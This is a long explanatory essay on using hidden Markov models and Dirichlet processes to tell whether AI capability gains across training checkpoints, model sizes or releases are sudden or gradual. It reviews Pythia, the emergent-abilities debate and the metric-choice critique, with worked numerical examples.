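# Infinite hidden Markov models for telling sudden from gradual gains in AI capability

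## Checkpoints, scaling runs and the question of sudden gains

An infinite hidden Markov model (iHMM) is a statistical model that divides a sequence of measurements into stretches within which the underlying process stays the same. The analyst does not have to specify in advance how many kinds of stretch there are, and the model can reuse an old label when an earlier pattern returns. Ghahramani (2013), in *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling*, lists among its uses working out who is speaking when in a recording. The model suits this task because the number of speakers may be unknown and the same people speak repeatedly.

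Evidence about the abilities of AI systems also comes as a series of measurements, made by testing a system and later testing it or its successor again. Sometimes the scores rise gradually and sometimes they jump, and it can be hard to tell which happened from a few noisy scores. An iHMM looks like a natural tool for this, though nobody seems to have published work fitting one to benchmark scores. Whether it would work depends first on what the measurements are.

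### Inside one training run

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. A training run is one training of one model from start to finish, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. Anyone who has a checkpoint can load it and test the model as it was when the copy was saved.

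The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of open models, largely so that people could do this. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 300 billion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint at step 0, before any learning, then at every power of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps to the end. Each run therefore has 154 checkpoints, while the other model families in their comparison offered at most 30.

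The checkpoints are very unevenly spaced. Eleven cover the first 512 steps, and after step 1,000 they are 1,000 steps apart. This matters because an ordinary hidden Markov model counts observations, not training steps. Without adjustment, it would treat the interval between steps 1 and 2 exactly like the interval between steps 100,000 and 101,000.

Two runs with the same design still come out somewhat different if they use different seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the Pythia training with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which added 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. The bigger models have no such repeats. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost roughly 10 million dollars and decided to train one copy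 of each. So if the 12-billion-parameter model's curve has an odd bump, there is no second run to show whether it would recur.

The curve consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage right. LAMBADA, for instance, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the finished 12-billion-parameter model gets 70.5% right.

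### Three different horizontal axes

The horizontal axis on a chart of rising AI scores can show training steps, model size (or the computing power used to train the model), or release date. These charts look much alike, and people often read one kind as if it were another.

Scores from different steps of a training run all come from a single network. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, scored 68.4% on LAMBADA at step 93,000 and 70.5% at the end of training, a gain of about two points in 50,000 steps. A real jump between steps would reflect a change in that network during training.

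A chart by size compares the members of a scaling run, a set of models trained alike but with increasing size, data or compute. The three smallest Pythia models have final LAMBADA scores of 18.5%, 32.8% and 51.6%, in order of size. Each later step up in size adds only three to five points. Each model is a separately trained network. The biggest gain, 19 points, is between 160 million and 410 million parameters, and the suite has no model between those sizes to show whether accuracy rises steadily or jumps within that range. The long dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and present in large ones, began with charts of this kind. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how part of that dispute has since moved to the training process.

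Capability can also be plotted by release date. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take three successive models from the company Anthropic, released in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, which scored 145, 152 and 161 on an index that merges many benchmarks. A company can change the size, the data and the training method between releases, and it also chooses the release date. Anterola and colleagues point out that a firm could hold a model back so that its measured rate of progress stays under a limit. A jump on this axis may matter a great deal to the world, but it reflects what a company or an industry has released rather than how one system developed over time.

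The choice of axis also changes what an iHMM would mean. An iHMM assumes that what comes next depends on the current state of the process. This is true of training steps, since the network at step 50,000 developed from the network at step 49,000. But the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained separately from the 160-million-parameter one. An analyst can still order the models by size and divide them into regimes (unbroken stretches that share a label). This may be a useful description, but the order does not show one process changing over time.

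### What can happen between two tests

Every test takes computing time, so a model with 154 checkpoints may not have a score for each one. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore scored the early checkpoints up to step 1,000 and then one every 10,000 steps from step 3,000 on, for a total of 27. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models handle words with more than one meaning, used all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model but only 20 of the 410-million-parameter one.

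Kendiukhov recounts a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at using earlier parts of a text, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At Pythia's batch size, that is roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400. The testing schedule goes from step 1,000 to step 3,000, so the whole transition could fall between two consecutive tests. Those tests would give the same two scores whether the change took 50 steps or 1,000. The only checkpoint saved between them, at step 2,000, would allow one more test.

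Testing only a few checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. Biderman and colleagues report a "significant phase change" after step 65,000, when accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begins to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. Part of their evidence is the gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers on a multiplication task, which they report at six checkpoints, 26,000 steps apart. For the 12-billion model, with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap is 13, 29, 47, 58, 72 and 76 points. This looks like a ramp, a rise spread over many measurements, and nothing special seems to happen at step 65,000, the third figure. The 2.8-billion model fits their account better, at 13, 34, 34, 46, 67 and 66 points, with a pause and then a second climb. Six checkpoints are too few to choose between the two readings, and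 the suite has 25 untested checkpoints in each interval.

The gaps between checkpoints are a practical problem for companies that test their systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards as soon as a model under development reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). If ability rises slowly, a check at one checkpoint is also decent evidence about the next few thousand steps, but if it can jump, a model may pass one check and be well above the threshold before the next. Release dates matter too, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety rules that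 refer to a faster rate of AI progress.

### Priors, posteriors and hidden states

A time series is a set of measurements whose order carries information. Measurements from the checkpoints of a training run are a time series because we need their order to tell when the model improved, whereas a class's average exam score is the same whatever order the papers are in.

These methods are Bayesian, meaning they use probabilities to express how sure one should be about something unknown. The prior is the set of probabilities one holds before seeing the data. The likelihood of an explanation is how probable the observed data would be if that explanation were true. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the set of probabilities one should hold after seeing the data.

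Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a model's ability jumped between two particular checkpoints. The later checkpoint scores six points higher. Noise alone could produce that rise, but say it is four times as probable if there was a jump. The probability of a jump then increases from 5% to about 17%. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence, so if a fresh set of questions favours a jump by the same factor of four, the probability becomes about 46%. The researcher should still think it slightly more probable that there was no jump.

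Ghahramani answers the common objection to depending on a prior by arguing that every model makes assumptions, that using a prior forces the analyst to write them down where others can challenge them, and that the prior's influence generally fades with enough data. The last point is less secure for AI capability, because twenty-seven tests of a training run, or three releases from one company, may well not be enough data. In Ghahramani's example, a straight-line model whose slope may lie between −1 and +1 is very different from one whose slope may lie between −100 and +100. Similarly, an analyst whose prior allows only gentle slopes in benchmark scores has ruled out sudden gains before seeing any data.

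The remaining idea is the hidden state. Ghahramani illustrates it with ion channels, molecules that let electric current pass and that switch between several shapes. Experimenters cannot see the shape, so they have to infer it at each moment from a noisy measurement of the current. A hidden Markov model formalizes this set-up. At every time point, the process is in one unobserved state from a list, and each state produces measurements with their own distribution.

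For a training run, the time points would be checkpoints and the measurements would be scores. A state might correspond to "guessing at random" or "answers the easy questions", although the method only groups the checkpoints and a person has to name the groups. An ordinary hidden Markov model needs the number of states in advance. The infinite version puts no limit on that number, though any actual series uses only some of the states. Ghahramani gives two reasons to want this: we may believe that no finite number of states could describe the process well, or that the number is finite but unknown. The second reason is probably the one that usually applies to training runs.

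### Steady, abrupt or repeated change

A series of scores that ends higher than it began could reflect a steady rise in ability or one or more abrupt changes. If the changes were abrupt, we also want to know between which measurements they happened and whether ability ever returned to an earlier condition. Such a return is plausible, since Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy improved mostly after step 1,000 and then dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest of their five.

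Whether gains look sudden or gradual can depend on the measure, even for a single model. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, note that learning looks gradual by some metrics, while other researchers have found sudden shifts in particular behaviours. In their own data, the checkpoint at step 256,000 in one run of a 345-million-parameter model was such an outlier that it visibly widened the error band for the whole group of runs. A method for finding regimes must be able to avoid treating a single stray checkpoint like this as a new phase of learning.

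Noise in the scores makes it harder to tell sudden gains from gradual ones. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 63.5% at step 93,000 and 54.8% at the end of training. Each figure has an error of about five points either way, so the drop is smaller than the two errors combined. Five of the eight finished Pythia models score exactly 36.5% on this test, and 36.5 and 63.5 add up to 100. That would happen on yes-or-no questions if some models gave one fixed answer throughout and another model gave the opposite one. Switching from one fixed answer to the other would move the score by 27 points without the model learning anything about pronouns.

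The tests also change, sometimes while the model stays the same. When five worked examples precede each question, the finished 12-billion model, with its weights unchanged, falls from 54.8% to 36.5% on the pronoun test. Over years the tests change more, as old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them. The three Anthropic scores above come from the company's own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the public version of the same index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Joining the two series could create a jump where they meet.

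## What counts as a sudden rise

People who disagree about whether AI abilities appear suddenly often mean different things by "suddenly". A score can jump between two neighbouring measurements, climb fast over a dozen measurements, or begin climbing at a new, sustained rate. Each pattern needs its own numerical definition, because almost any rise looks sudden if the measurements are far enough apart.

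### Jump, steep ramp and trend break

Suppose a series of tests gives scores y₁, y₂, y₃, … at positions x₁, x₂, x₃, … on the horizontal axis. The change from one score to the next is dᵢ = yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ, and the gap is the distance between their positions.

A jump is a change that is large against both the noise and the usual change:

|dᵢ| ≥ k × max(s, m)

Here s is the standard error of the difference between two scores, roughly the difference that noise alone typically produces. The usual change, m, is the median size of the neighbouring changes, two on each side. The analyst has to choose the threshold k, and the examples below use 4.

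A ramp is a rise from measurement i to measurement j that is clear of the noise (yⱼ − yᵢ ≥ k × s) and contains no jump. It is a steep ramp if it also satisfies

(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ r × (average rate over the whole series)

with r set at, say, 3.

A trend break takes two straight lines to describe:

expected score = u + v·x + h·[x ≥ τ] + c·max(0, x − τ)

The square bracket equals 1 from position τ onwards and 0 before it. The level starts at u and the rate starts at v. At τ, the level shifts by h and the rate changes by c. The series has a trend break if c is clearly different from zero and the new rate lasts to the end, whether or not h is zero. The question of whether successive model releases have sped up is about c.

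None of these thresholds is standard. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models, has its own "emergence score", which divides the whole rise by the typical size of a change. Oddly, a steady climb can get a higher emergence score than a jump. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, even though the last change counts as a jump by the formula above unless the noise is very large. A perfectly steady climb in 153 equal changes, one for each pair of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, would get 153.

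### Spacing, axis and scale

In an imaginary run, a score follows a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, from 20% to 80%. The middle of the rise is at step 50,000, most of it takes about 9,000 steps, and s is 3 points. Tests every 10,000 steps, on the schedule used for the repeated Pythia runs, would give 22% at step 43,000 and 69% at step 53,000, a jump of 47 points. Tests every 1,000 steps would find no change bigger than about 7 points, so the same rise would be a steep ramp. If the series stopped at step 49,000, the rise would look like a trend break, because the curve would not yet have flattened. Whether a rise counts as a jump therefore depends on the spacing of the tests, and a jump shows only that most of the rise took less time than the gap between two tests.

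Switching the horizontal axis from linear to logarithmic leaves each change dᵢ the same but alters rates, and therefore ramps and trend breaks. If a score rises by 0.6 points every 1,000 steps, it reaches 0.6 at step 1,000, 6 at step 10,000 and 60 at step 100,000. Those three points are equally spaced horizontally on a logarithmic axis, so steady progress looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The axis also affects jumps indirectly, because people who think in powers of ten tend to measure at powers of ten.

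The vertical scale matters just as much. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so many statisticians prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the proportion of correct answers. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. A gain of half a unit adds about 1 percentage point to a score of 2% and 12 points to a score of 50%, so a steady rise in log-odds traces an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted as percentages.

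### The claim of 2022

The debate over sudden gains in language models mostly goes back to a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On the paper's charts, which mostly put training compute on a logarithmic axis, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

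"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of sudden rises. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed when it was scaled up from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

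This definition doesn't require a jump, since a trend break that starts from chance performance would also satisfy it. The last PaLM comparison also spans a roughly tenfold increase in compute, with no model in between.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that a test which gives credit only for a completely correct answer might make many small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also checked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, and found that it was improving among small models whose scores were still near random. But they argued that sharp rises also occur in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and that a change of metric doesn't explain why the final score starts to rise sharply where it does.

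### The reply of 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that caveat into a full alternative explanation. Their argument has five parts:

1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration they use a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative.
2. The probability p of getting a single token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
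3. Many tests give credit only if all T tokens of the answer are right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the expected score is about p^T.
4. That score stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the flat part look flatter still, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually get nothing right in a hundred.
5. A measure based on the number of wrong tokens, about T(1 − p), has no such flat stretch.

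So a chart can show a cliff although nothing sudden happened in the models.

An answer of ten tokens makes this concrete:

| Right per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right | Log-odds, per token | Log-odds, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% | 1.39 | −2.12 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% | 2.20 | −0.62 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 2.94 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 4.60 | 2.25 |

The score for whole answers, known as exact match, changes by 24, 25 and 31 points. This is a gradual rise that looks sudden only in comparison with the scores before it. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% lifts exact match from 0.1% to 2.8%, which hardly shows on a chart. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 99%, a slightly smaller gain, adds about 80 points to exact match.

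Log-odds show the early progress more clearly. The first of those gains raises the exact-match log-odds by 3.4 units and the second by 4.4. But log-odds aren't a neutral scale either. The move from 95% to 99% per token is the smallest change in the table in percentage points but the largest in log-odds. Estimating log-odds also takes a lot of data when accuracy is near zero, since a model with no correct answers has log-odds of minus infinity. If the true accuracy is 0.1%, a test needs about 10,000 questions for the expected number of correct answers to reach ten.

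Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of grading whole answers, the sudden rises became gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise. How much this proves depends on how common those metrics are in BIG-Bench. More convincingly, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a sudden rise in the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the sudden rises disappeared. They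 could also create sudden rises in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

They wrote that some claimed emergent abilities are probably mirages, but that large models may have real ones. Their own evidence of smoothness is also limited by the spacing of the four GPT-3 sizes, which were 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last gap is a factor of 26. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, a 2024 study, also used four model configurations and acknowledges that so few points give only a limited view of the curve's true shape.

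### How fast must the loss fall?

The exact-match metric can't produce a sudden rise on its own. For the model in the table to go from 80% to 99% per token, its loss per token has to fall from 0.223 to 0.010, or about 22-fold. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured how average loss falls with size across six Pythia models and found a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, a 22-fold fall would take roughly 10¹⁶ times as many parameters. For exact-match accuracy to rise from 11% to 90% within a tenfold increase in size, the exponent would have to be about 1.35. Longer answers don't make the rise steeper, because a larger T in the formula only shifts the exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis.

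Schaeffer and colleagues fairly point out that their argument doesn't depend on the power law. But the loss on the task still has to fall far faster than the average loss, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why it would.

Multiple-choice tests raise a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hidden score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of scale, and a benchmark that records only whether the score has passed a threshold. The result for one question jumps from 0 to 1, but a benchmark has many questions, and their thresholds may differ. If the hidden score rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute, and the thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the share of questions passed goes from 10% to 90% while compute grows 1.8-fold. With a standard deviation of one unit, the same rise takes about 370-fold growth.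 Thresholds therefore explain a sudden rise well on a narrow test of near-identical questions, but less well on a mixed exam such as MMLU.

### Objections and later evidence

Some of the best counter-evidence comes from MMLU. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both measures still showed a tipping point, at the same place as accuracy. The Brier score had made LaMDA's sharp rises disappear, so a smooth metric evidently removes some sharp rises but not others. However, the paper plots performance against the model's overall loss, and a bend that is sharp against loss needn't be sharp against training steps. The result looks more like a trend break than a jump.

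*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, also from 2024, raises a different objection to the idea that all emergence is a mirage. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. Layers come in whole numbers, so there are no intermediate depths to test between too few layers and enough. This is a strong counterexample, but the task is artificial and provides little evidence about how often ordinary abilities work this way.

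Other critics think the debate is about the wrong thing. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a new capability is a property of the network, which a given metric may miss, and that the only real way to detect it is to examine the network's internals. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and defines emergence as a whole having abilities that its parts lack. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether a rise was sudden, because a system can be emergent in this sense and still improve gradually.

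Examining a model's internals doesn't always give a simple answer either. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, from 2025, found models that gradually built up internal features with no visible gain in performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, also cites work in which many attention heads (components that pick out relevant earlier text) each changed gradually but together produced a sharp change in behaviour. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden gains but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures within single training runs.

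Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked whether a transition would still appear with training steps on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and reported a distinct transition in word length, correct words and vocabulary that didn't appear in the loss. They present these measures as free of arbitrary cut-offs, but a word counts as correct only if every character fits. This is another exact-match measure, so smooth progress per character could account for at least part of the transition.

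### A smooth total made of sudden parts

A smooth curve can also be the sum of many sudden gains. Michaud and colleagues proposed a model in which a network learns each piece of knowledge suddenly but improves smoothly overall. They hypothesized that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or "quanta", which a network has either learned or not, and that networks learn the most useful pieces first. They also hypothesized that the frequency with which the pieces come up follows a power law, so that piece number k matters for a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is now a positive number.

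If learning a piece lowers the loss from b to a wherever that piece matters, a network that has learned the first n pieces has an average loss of about

a + C × (b − a) × n^−α

where C is a constant. This is a smooth power law in n. If each piece also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the familiar smooth scaling curve follows. It also accounts for the fast-falling loss that the metric argument needs, because the loss on a task that depends on one piece can collapse while the average barely moves.

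To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem from 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even, and the subtasks differed in frequency, with α set at 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The hundredth most common subtask makes up about one example in 1,800. Going from guessing to perfect accuracy on it would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark could detect.

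The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes and found that a few tokens improved at one particular size, but most improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many pieces at once. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any gradual curve could be the sum of many small jumps. *Physics of Skill Learning*, a 2025 follow-up, found that the hypothesis predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, from June 2026, still builds on it to explain why bigger models gain less when there is little new text to learn from.

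Zhao points out that averaging over easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold. Suppose scores on the easy half of a test are 60%, 50% and 60% at three successive model sizes, while scores on the hard half rise steadily from 20% to 30% to 40%. The overall score is then 40%, 40% and 50%, which looks like a plateau followed by a sudden rise.

### What a claim of suddenness must specify

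A usable claim about the imaginary run above would be that, on a linear axis of training steps, accuracy rose by 47 percentage points between tests at steps 43,000 and 53,000, and the standard error of the difference was 3 points. This includes the axis, the score, the spacing between tests and the noise level.

A jump should be compared with a smooth alternative. Some smooth curve will always fit if it can bend as sharply as needed between two tests, so there has to be a reason for the alternative's shape. For exact match, the obvious candidate is a smoothly rising per-token accuracy, raised to the power of the answer's length. For multiple choice, it is a smoothly rising hidden score that passes a realistic spread of thresholds. If the alternative fits about as well as a jump does, the data don't show a jump, however steep the chart looks. If it fits much worse, the data are good evidence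 of a sudden change, at least to within the spacing of the tests.

An analyst has to make the same choices before fitting an iHMM. The ordinary form ignores uneven spacing between observations, and switching from percentages to log-odds can move the boundaries it finds.

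## How an infinite hidden Markov model divides a time series

An iHMM combines a hidden Markov model, which describes how a process moves between states, with a Dirichlet process, which lets the number of states depend on the data. Most of the mechanism can be seen in a model with only two states.

### The finite hidden Markov model

A finite hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, K. Its starting probabilities give the chance of each state at the first time point. In its transition matrix, the entry in row i and column j, written π_ij, is the probability that the next state is j when the current state is i, so every row adds up to 1. Each state also has an emission distribution, which gives the probability of every possible score while the process is in that state. *An introduction to infinite HMMs for single molecule data analysis* (Sgouralis and Pressé, 2016) uses a bell curve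 for each state, with its own mean and spread.

The probability of a sequence of states s₁, …, s_T together with a sequence of scores y₁, …, y_T is then a product over the time points:

p(states, scores) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × p(yₜ | sₜ)

This formula makes the strong assumptions that the next state depends only on the current state and that each score depends only on the state at that moment. Scores within a regime therefore scatter around a fixed level, with no trend.

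An imaginary training run has two states. Scores average 25% in state A and 45% in state B, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both. The run is equally likely to start in either state, and from one checkpoint to the next it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Three checkpoints score 27%, 36% and 44%. The 27% clearly belongs to A and the 44% to B, but the 36% is almost halfway between the two averages.

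The forward-backward calculation finds the probability of each state at each checkpoint, starting with a forward pass through the scores in order. After the score of 27%, the probability of A is 99.8%. Applying the transition matrix gives 89.9% for A and 10.1% for B at the next checkpoint, before using its score. That score is 36%, where A's bell curve is at 0.089 of its peak height and B's is at 0.198. Multiplying each state's probability by its curve's relative height gives 0.080 for A and 0.020 for B. A's share is 0.080 out of a total of 0.100, so its probability is 80%.

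The backward pass then brings in the later scores. If the middle checkpoint is in A, reaching 44% almost certainly requires a switch, so the later score has a likelihood of only 0.099. If the middle checkpoint is in B, the likelihood is 0.882. Multiplying A's 80% by 0.099 and B's 20% by 0.882, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives B a probability of 69%.

| Score | Fit to A | Fit to B | Probability of B, from scores so far | Probability of B, from all three scores |
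|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.923 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 36% | 0.089 | 0.198 | 20% | 69% |
| 44% | 0.001 | 0.980 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Including the last score moves the most probable boundary one checkpoint earlier. Someone analysing a finished run can use all the scores, but a developer watching a run in progress has only the forward probabilities, so may date a change too late.

The model will also place a boundary where there is no jump. If six scores climb evenly, at 25, 29, 33, 37, 41 and 45%, the same two-state model gives a probability of about 71% to a single switch between 33% and 37%. Each state has one flat level, so the model can only fit the rise by splitting it in two, and a split in the middle fits best. With more states, it would fit the rise as a series of smaller steps.

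The calculation takes little compute. With ten states and 154 checkpoints, there are 10¹⁵⁴ possible sequences, but the forward pass needs only about T × K² multiplications, or 15,400. In practice the levels and transition probabilities are unknown too. The standard way to estimate them is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between running the forward-backward calculation and re-estimating them from the result.

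Choosing K is harder. A model with five states has 20 free transition probabilities, while a run with 27 tests contains only 26 transitions to estimate them from. Analysts usually fit models of several sizes and compare them. Zhou, Gao and Paninski (2020) describe this approach as computationally intensive and sometimes unreliable in *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*. They also note that a short series may leave the parameters very uncertain whatever the method.

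### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process doesn't require a choice of K. It allows an unlimited number of clusters but puts most of the probability on a few of them. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, describe it with a construction that the statistician Jayaram Sethuraman published in 1994. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction, whose length is the weight of cluster 1. Break a random fraction off what remains to get the weight of cluster 2, and continue without end. In symbols, where "~" means "has the distribution":

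v_k ~ Beta(1, γ)

β_k = v_k × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − v_{k−1})

θ_k ~ H

Here v_k is the fraction broken off at step k, β_k is the weight of cluster k, and θ_k is that cluster's parameter, such as its average score. The base distribution H, which might be a bell curve centred on 50%, describes which averages are plausible before we see any data. GEM(γ) is the distribution of the whole list of weights.

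The concentration parameter γ controls how fast the weights shrink, because the average fraction broken off is 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first five add up to 97% of the total. With γ = 4, the expected weights start at 20%, 16% and 13%, and the first five add up to 67%.

Averaging over all the ways the stick could break gives a simple rule for adding one observation at a time. If n observations are already in clusters and cluster k contains n_k of them, then

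probability of joining cluster k = n_k / (n + γ)

probability of starting a new cluster = γ / (n + γ)

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process. They imagine a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new customer tends to sit at a popular table but sometimes takes an empty one. Suppose that γ is 1 and ten checkpoints have split into clusters of 6 and 4. The next checkpoint joins the larger cluster with probability 6/11, joins the smaller with probability 4/11 and starts a new one with probability 1/11. These are prior probabilities, which the model then updates using the checkpoint's score.

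Adding up the chances of a new cluster gives the number of clusters to expect before seeing any scores:

| Concentration parameter γ | Expected clusters, 27 tests | Expected clusters, 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 17.8 |

The expected number of clusters grows roughly with the logarithm of the length of the series, so for γ = 1, doubling the number of checkpoints adds only about 0.7 of a cluster. The choice of γ matters more. The prior probability that all 154 checkpoints belong to one cluster is about 57% with γ = 0.1 but 1 in 154 with γ = 1. An analyst who picks γ = 1 because it looks neutral has therefore almost ruled out "nothing changed" in advance.

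### Clusters that ignore time

A Dirichlet-process mixture uses these weights to cluster data. Each observation gets a cluster label z_i, drawn with probabilities β, and a score drawn from that cluster's distribution:

β ~ GEM(γ)

z_i ~ β

y_i ~ F(θ_{z_i})

F is the family of distributions in use, such as bell curves. Only finitely many clusters can contain data, since there can't be more occupied clusters than observations.

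This is a good way to find out whether scores fall into groups, but not when they changed. The model treats observations as exchangeable, which Ghahramani defines as having the same joint probability in any order. Consider two series of six scores:

- Step: 31, 29, 30, 61, 59, 60
- Alternating: 31, 61, 29, 59, 30, 60

A Dirichlet-process mixture gives both series the same probability. It would probably find one cluster near 30% and another near 60% in each. It would also fail to distinguish a steady climb from the same scores in random order, so on its own it cannot tell a sudden gain from a gradual one.

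A hidden Markov model can tell the two series apart. Suppose it has one state near 30% and another near 60%, with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 for staying in a state and 0.1 for switching. The step series stays four times and switches once, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1. The alternating series switches five times, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, so the step series is 6,561 times as probable. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the model can instead learn from the alternating series that each state usually leads to the other.

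Biologists have had the same problem with measurements of gene activity over time. Beal and Krishnamurthy (2006), in *Gene Expression Time Course Clustering with Countably Infinite Hidden Markov Models*, complain that most existing methods for clustering genes would produce the same clusters if someone shuffled or even reversed the time points.

### One list of states for every row

Each row of an HMM's transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. Giving every row its own Dirichlet process would allow unlimited states, but no two rows could lead to the same state. Each process would draw its own clusters from H, and two independent draws from a continuous distribution never coincide. For example, state A might lead to a state with a level of 44.81%, and state B to a different state with a level of 45.02%. Fox and Jordan (2013), in *Mixed Membership Models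 for Time Series*, describe the same problem for collections of documents, where separate Dirichlet processes would prevent any two documents from sharing a topic.

Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen point out in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, first presented in 2001 and published in 2002, that the process would never visit any state twice. A new state has no earlier transitions to repeat, so its row could lead only to another new state, and every checkpoint in the time series would be in its own regime.

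An infinite hidden Markov model chooses each next state by a rule with two levels. From the current state, the process usually repeats a transition it has made from that state before, with a probability that depends on how often it has made that transition. Otherwise it uses a shared list called the "oracle". The oracle either picks an existing state, in proportion to how often it has picked that state before from any current state, or creates a new one, with a probability governed by γ. Because every state uses the same oracle, a newly created state can lead back to an old one.
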